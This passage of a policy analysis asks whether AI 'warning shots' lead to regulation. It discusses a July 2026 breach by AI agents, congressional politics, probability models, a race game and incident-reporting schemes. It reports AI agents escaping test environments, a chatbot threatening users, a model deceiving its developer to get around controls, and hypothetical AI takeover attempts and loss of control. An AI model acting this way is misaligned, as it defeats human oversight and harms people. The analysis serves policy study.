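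Only the July breach combined a confirmed victim with no human attacker. This may explain the size of the response, though four incidents are too few to prove it. The breach may also have been more serious than the others. Digital Spirits notes that OpenAI's model had found a previously unknown security flaw, while Anthropic's three cases appeared less severe. The disclosures also came in quick succession, which made it harder to dismiss any of them as a fluke.

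Some of the response in September was to people rather than to the breach. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that the companies were gambling with people's lives. The Associated Press reported on 10 September that legislators also appeared to be reacting to him. In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues had listed resignation on grounds of conscience among the events with high signal value. Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon's announcement. Without these two interventions, the breach might have faded from attention after the August letters, as the espionage campaign had. But the breach probably made Coxon's warning more believable, so it makes little sense to credit the response to either alone.

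### After the elections

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They also gained six governorships and the attorney general's office in five more states, so state laws and lawsuits may come before any federal law. Republican-governed Florida had already sought in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

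*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many voters were worried about data centres' use of electricity and water, and in the same elections voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict them, so the figure does not measure support for safety rules. A better guide is a September AP-NORC poll, reported in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But that question was about speed, not any particular law, and one poll cannot show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

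On 4 December the kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act were both still pending in the House. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, wanted his bill passed before the old Congress ended on 3 January. Neither bill was part of a larger bill that was sure to pass, as the runway provisions were in 2024. Congress was working on its annual defence bill, but the AI measures most likely to be included were limits on chip exports to China, which had gained support because of a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive rather than because of the breach.

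The parties also disagree about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan was rewriting it in November so that stricter state laws would survive, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The Associated Press reported no consensus on which of the main ideas, including independent testing and compulsory incident reports, could get into a final law.

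Even if every Senate Democrat votes for a bill, the new Democratic majorities need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The kill switch and incident reporting have supporters in both parties, so a narrow law on those subjects looks more likely than a licensing system. But bipartisan technology bills have failed in Congress before, including one on children's online safety that has stalled repeatedly.

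Four and a half months is also a short time to judge a response. The NRC took about seventeen months to finish its emergency planning rule after Three Mile Island, even though it already had the power to write one. No federal agency has comparable power over AI developers. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of future AI incidents and advise Congress on them. Clayton's task force should deliver its assessment by about the end of January 2027, when committees under Democratic chairs will be able to question him about it.

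## How far can forecasts rely on AI warning shots to bring regulation?

Many forecasts of AI policy assume that a limited AI failure will occur and prompt governments to act. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) calls this expected event a "Chernobyl moment". The July 2026 breach tested the assumption on a smaller scale. Officials blamed the developer, but more than four months later they had not adopted a binding federal rule in response.

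### Four chances to multiply

For the assumption to hold, four things have to happen.

- An event occurs while there is still time to prevent something worse.
- People notice the event and blame AI for it.
- A government responds with a binding rule.
- The rule fits the danger.

Suppose a warning shot occurs in time, and there is a 0.5 chance that people notice it and blame AI, a 0.3 chance that a binding rule then follows, and a 0.5 chance that the rule fits the risk. The chance of getting a suitable rule is the product of these, 7.5 per cent. If the warning shot had only a 0.8 chance of occurring in time, the result would be 6 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has good enough records to estimate the real ones.

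If there are five independent events, each with a 7.5 per cent chance of bringing regulation, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.925^5, or about 32 per cent. But the events may affect each other. People may get used to incidents, so that each one halves the next one's chance, or incidents may build pressure, so that each one raises the next one's chance by half.

| Events in time | Independent | Each halves the next one's chance | Each raises the next one's chance by half |
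|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 14% | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 32% | 14% | 68% |

If each event halves the chance that the next will bring regulation, even an endless series has only just over a 14 per cent chance of doing so. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how one incident affects the response to the next, as well as how many to expect. Repeated incidents in other industries have had different effects. Relief valves stuck at Babcock and Wilcox reactors at least nine times before Three Mile Island without prompting much change, whereas the runway near-collisions of early 2023 probably drew more attention as a cluster than any one of them would have alone.

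The five events would also share a political setting. Suppose there is an even chance that the government will refuse any AI rule, and that otherwise each event has a 15 per cent chance of success. A single event still has a 7.5 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 28 per cent, rather than the 32 per cent it would be if the events were independent.

The calculation can also be too pessimistic. Dividing an outcome into enough steps and giving each a modest chance can make any outcome look unlikely. An event shocking enough for the public to blame AI is also more likely than an average incident to lead to a rule, so the 0.3 has to be estimated for events of that kind.

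### What makes people see a warning

Campaigners for a halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, doubt that any likely event would meet all the criteria they consider necessary for an effective response. They say the event must come early enough, happen quickly, make a strong impression and surprise people. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody must have a workable policy ready.

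A pandemic created with AI's help would certainly draw attention, but investigators might never prove AI's part in it. Investigators still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. Governments would also want AI to help them develop vaccines. A striking military use of AI would probably make other governments want the same weapon.

A cyberattack on essential services is a stronger candidate for a warning shot. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company stopped its pipeline, and drivers in the south-eastern United States ran short of petrol. People would notice an AI-run attack with similar effects, but officials might respond by buying AI defences, as the House committee's chairman recommended after the espionage campaign of 2025.

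These judgements come from people who already want governments to act without waiting, and their criteria describe an event that could stop superintelligence research. A rule requiring companies to report incidents would take much less to pass. The July breach was sudden, surprising and clearly the work of AI agents, and it turned some legislators against the developers. But it did little damage that the public could see, and nobody had a rule ready for that kind of accident.

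In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a warning works only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that this would reduce suffering and costs. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, and some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

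Her own example of a successful warning is ChatGPT. She had studied why many experts doubted that a computer could use language like a person, so the program changed her view of AI at once, and she left her job to campaign. But one person's change of mind is weak evidence about how legislatures respond, and as a campaigner she has an interest in concluding that campaigns matter. The comparison of fourteen events gives her some support, since organised advocates were present in eight of the nine that led to a binding rule. The Torrance case counts against her view because residents organised only after the explosion there, though they won only voluntary commitments.

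A reader of Elmore's post added a more basic objection by the essayist Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened users, but many people found the threats funny because it could not carry them out. Gwern expects this to recur, because an AI system too weak to do harm will usually look incompetent when it tries. His conclusion that there will be no warning shots at all goes too far, since several senators treated the July breach as a warning. But his objection applies to many forecasts, because anyone who predicts that "a warning shot" will bring regulation can say after each failure that the event was not a real one. To be checkable, a forecast has to define the event and the rule beforehand.

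### What past treaties needed

Some forecasters expect international agreement, which is harder to obtain than a national rule. Studies of past crises suggest such agreement depends on five conditions: an institution that can bring governments together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible interests, and a solution that somebody has already worked out.

Chernobyl met most of these conditions. Fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany, and experts could trace it to one reactor. The IAEA already employed nuclear and legal specialists, and both Cold War blocs belonged to it. Within five months, governments had agreed on two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance. The 2011 Fukushima accident is also rated 7 on the IAEA's scale, but led only to a non-binding action plan.

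Three Mile Island caused no harm outside the United States and led to no treaty. But in 1982 the IAEA began sending teams to review plants at governments' request, and after Chernobyl the world's nuclear operators formed an association modelled partly on INPO, the body the US industry set up after Three Mile Island. An event can therefore make a later response easier even if it leads to no agreement.

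The ozone hole is the closest of these cases to a warning without casualties. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. The industry resisted regulation for about ten years. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By then the UN's environment agency had prepared a legal framework, and the chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes it could profit from.

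AI meets fewer of the five conditions. No international body for AI has both technical staff like the IAEA's and the same standing among rival governments, and investigators may find it hard to tell whether a developer, a user or an attacker caused a failure. But the harm could easily cross borders, and some remedies are cheap. Because there are only a handful of famous crises, and everyone knows their outcomes, the conditions are more useful as a list of things to prepare than for calculating a probability.

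### A race in which the disaster cancels out

A warning might also convince everyone of the danger without changing anything. Tan, a finance scholar, concludes this from a model of two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work.

Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, π the probability that the system is safe and *D* the loss each rival suffers in a catastrophe. The rival that does not deploy first gets a share *S* of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

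first to deploy = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

other rival = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs because a catastrophe would hurt both rivals. It therefore cancels out when a player compares the payoffs to decide whether to go first. Going first is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing.

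| | Catastrophe costs each 2,000 | Catastrophe costs each 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 90 − 200 − 10 = −120 | 90 − 2,000 − 10 = −1,920 |
| Let the rival deploy | −200 | −2,000 |
| Advantage of going first | 80 | 80 |

A warning that makes both rivals think a catastrophe would be ten times worse leaves the advantage of going first at 80. If each rival thinks its own system is safer, the warning can speed up the race. For a player that puts its own chance of safety at 90 per cent and its rival's at 80 per cent, the advantage of going first rises from 280 to 2,080 when the loss from a catastrophe rises from 2,000 to 20,000.

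The result depends on leaving out a third possibility, that neither rival deploys. Both would then get zero, which is better than any payoff in the table. Tan omits it because he assumes the race is already under way and each side expects the other to continue. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which the rivals can still choose whether to race and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe is larger than the advantage of being first.

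In the example, a player who is sure that the rival will wait compares the payoff from deploying with zero, the payoff from waiting. If the player estimates the loss from a catastrophe at 500, deploying is worth 90 − 50 − 10 = 30, so the player deploys. If a warning raises the estimate to 2,000, deploying is worth 90 − 200 − 10 = −120, so the player waits. A warning can therefore prevent deployment when rivals can check on each other.

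A warning could also lower people's estimate of π, the chance of safety, instead of raising *D*, and π does not cancel out. But in the example, π would have to fall below 10 per cent before going first lost its advantage.

Tan also assumes that the players are identical, that neither is averse to risk and that the winner takes nearly everything. He argues that adding players would not change the result, but he leaves for later work the case in which a catastrophe hurts some players more than others. OpenAI decided in September 2026 to pause training of its most capable models, which shows that a company can hold back in a competitive market. This is weak evidence against Tan's model, though, because nobody has yet had to decide whether to deploy AGI. His model fits Republican senators' argument that the United States must not fall behind China.

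In Tan's view, a warning would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could require developers to deposit money that they would lose if they deployed without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to make a developer as cautious as the two rivals' joint interest requires, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments. Governments could also have the rivals share the prize. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 2,000, the loser would need about 49 per cent. A law that only required companies to report incidents would leave the payoffs almost unchanged.

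### Why early failures might still help

The strongest part of the hopeful view is its claim that a warning will come in time. If AI abilities grow gradually, systems too weak to succeed at something dangerous will try it, fail and get caught before stronger ones appear. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 support this, since agents got out of their test environments, did limited harm and left records that investigators could study.

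Tan cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano as predicting that a limited disaster would bring cooperation. Other researchers have understood Christiano to expect a good chance of conspicuous early failures, perhaps including a failed attempt by AI systems to take power. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that there might be no "fire alarm", and that even if everyone agreed about the risk, the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people could hand so much work to AI systems that they would eventually be unable to reverse the change. After that point, even a failure obvious to everyone might come too late.

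Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a halt to AI development in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write on the companion page *Will there be warning shots?* that whether such events will happen is "not an easy call". It seems clear to them that the world is unprepared to use warning shots, though they can imagine an international coalition that already monitors AI closely learning from a near escape. Christiano disagrees with them about much else, but he also leaves room for useful warnings and doubts that governments would respond well.

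Repeated incidents could help even if none is dramatic. They give journalists and legislators a pattern to point to, and engineers real failures to study. One reader of Elmore's post compared studying these failures to air-accident investigation and thought safety research could not do without it. Engineers can benefit without a new law, because developers can still repair faults. The benefit to legislators is less certain, since people may come to see each new incident as normal.

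### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Mandatory reporting would let officials learn of a danger without a dramatic event if companies had to report before harm occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that as of April 2026 no binding AI framework required reports of near misses. The EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law on advanced models mostly required reports only after harm had occurred. By their reading, a California developer whose model was stolen would have to report the theft as a critical incident only if it led to death, injury or property damage. The main exception was for a model that deceived its developer to get around controls.

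One proposal is that three kinds of event should trigger a response regardless of how much harm they have caused so far: an AI system helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model, and a developer losing control of an AI system. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox, so that officials have time to prevent an outbreak.

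Gomez and colleagues applied all eight of their criteria to ten incidents. They judged that five warranted an international response and two an alert, and they set three aside. One of the alerts concerned an exposed database from which researchers took about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access credentials in under three minutes. One of the three they set aside was an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria and chose the incidents themselves, and other assessors might have classified some differently. But the poison plot shows that even a good reporting rule can miss a danger if nobody can establish AI's role.

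*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes defining what counts as an incident before a developer releases a system. The developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. For example, if the developer had claimed that its system could not help an amateur attack the electricity grid, and then found a user getting such help, it would have to report this even if the attack never took place. The agency could investigate and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

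This resembles the rules for nuclear plants. In 2024 an American utility told the NRC that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Ortega recognises that developers might make as few claims as possible to have less to report, and suggests that the agency could review each case before release. A larger gap is that his scheme covers only publicly released systems. The July breach involved an unreleased prototype in a test, so at least that part would have fallen outside the scheme, though he notes that developers could also write cases for systems they use internally.

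Some dangers may build up too slowly to produce an incident. *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes loss of control over AI as a gradual process and proposes five levels of severity. From level 4, people may no longer be able to reverse the problem. Fixed levels could help officials notice slow change. In experiments on climate change, people felt more urgency when shown whether a lake had frozen each winter than when shown a temperature curve. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar approach for harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, with an alert when their rate rises above an agreed limit.

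All of these schemes still need somebody to act on the reports. The FAA had years of records of close passes at Reagan National but did not move the helicopter route.

### Writing the rule first

Legislators can also draft a rule before an event makes it popular. A commenter on Elmore's post recommended keeping finished proposals ready and building relationships with policymakers in advance. Legislators had such proposals in 1986 for chemical disclosure and in 2024 for cockpit recordings. Drafting early leaves time to check that a bill fits the danger. But four of the five events that led to no binding rule also had a remedy ready, so a draft is not enough without pressure to adopt it.

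Legislators could go further and pass a law in advance that gives an agency powers it could use only after a defined event, such as the theft of a model. The agency could then act without waiting for a new statute, as the NRC did after Three Mile Island. Defining that event would be hard, and the agency might still hesitate to use its powers.

The four chances can be used to estimate roughly what such preparation could achieve. Suppose reporting rules raised the chance that people notice an event and blame AI from 0.5 to 0.8, and advance drafting raised the chance that a rule fits by the same amount. Even if the chance that a binding rule follows stayed at 0.3, one event would then have a 19 per cent chance of producing a binding rule that fits, up from 7.5 per cent. Over five events, the chance of at least one such rule would be 66 per cent if the events were independent, or 33 per cent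 if each event halved the chance for the next.

Forecasts that make regulation depend on a warning shot also leave out laws that pass without one. California, New York and Illinois adopted laws on the most advanced AI models before the July breach became public.
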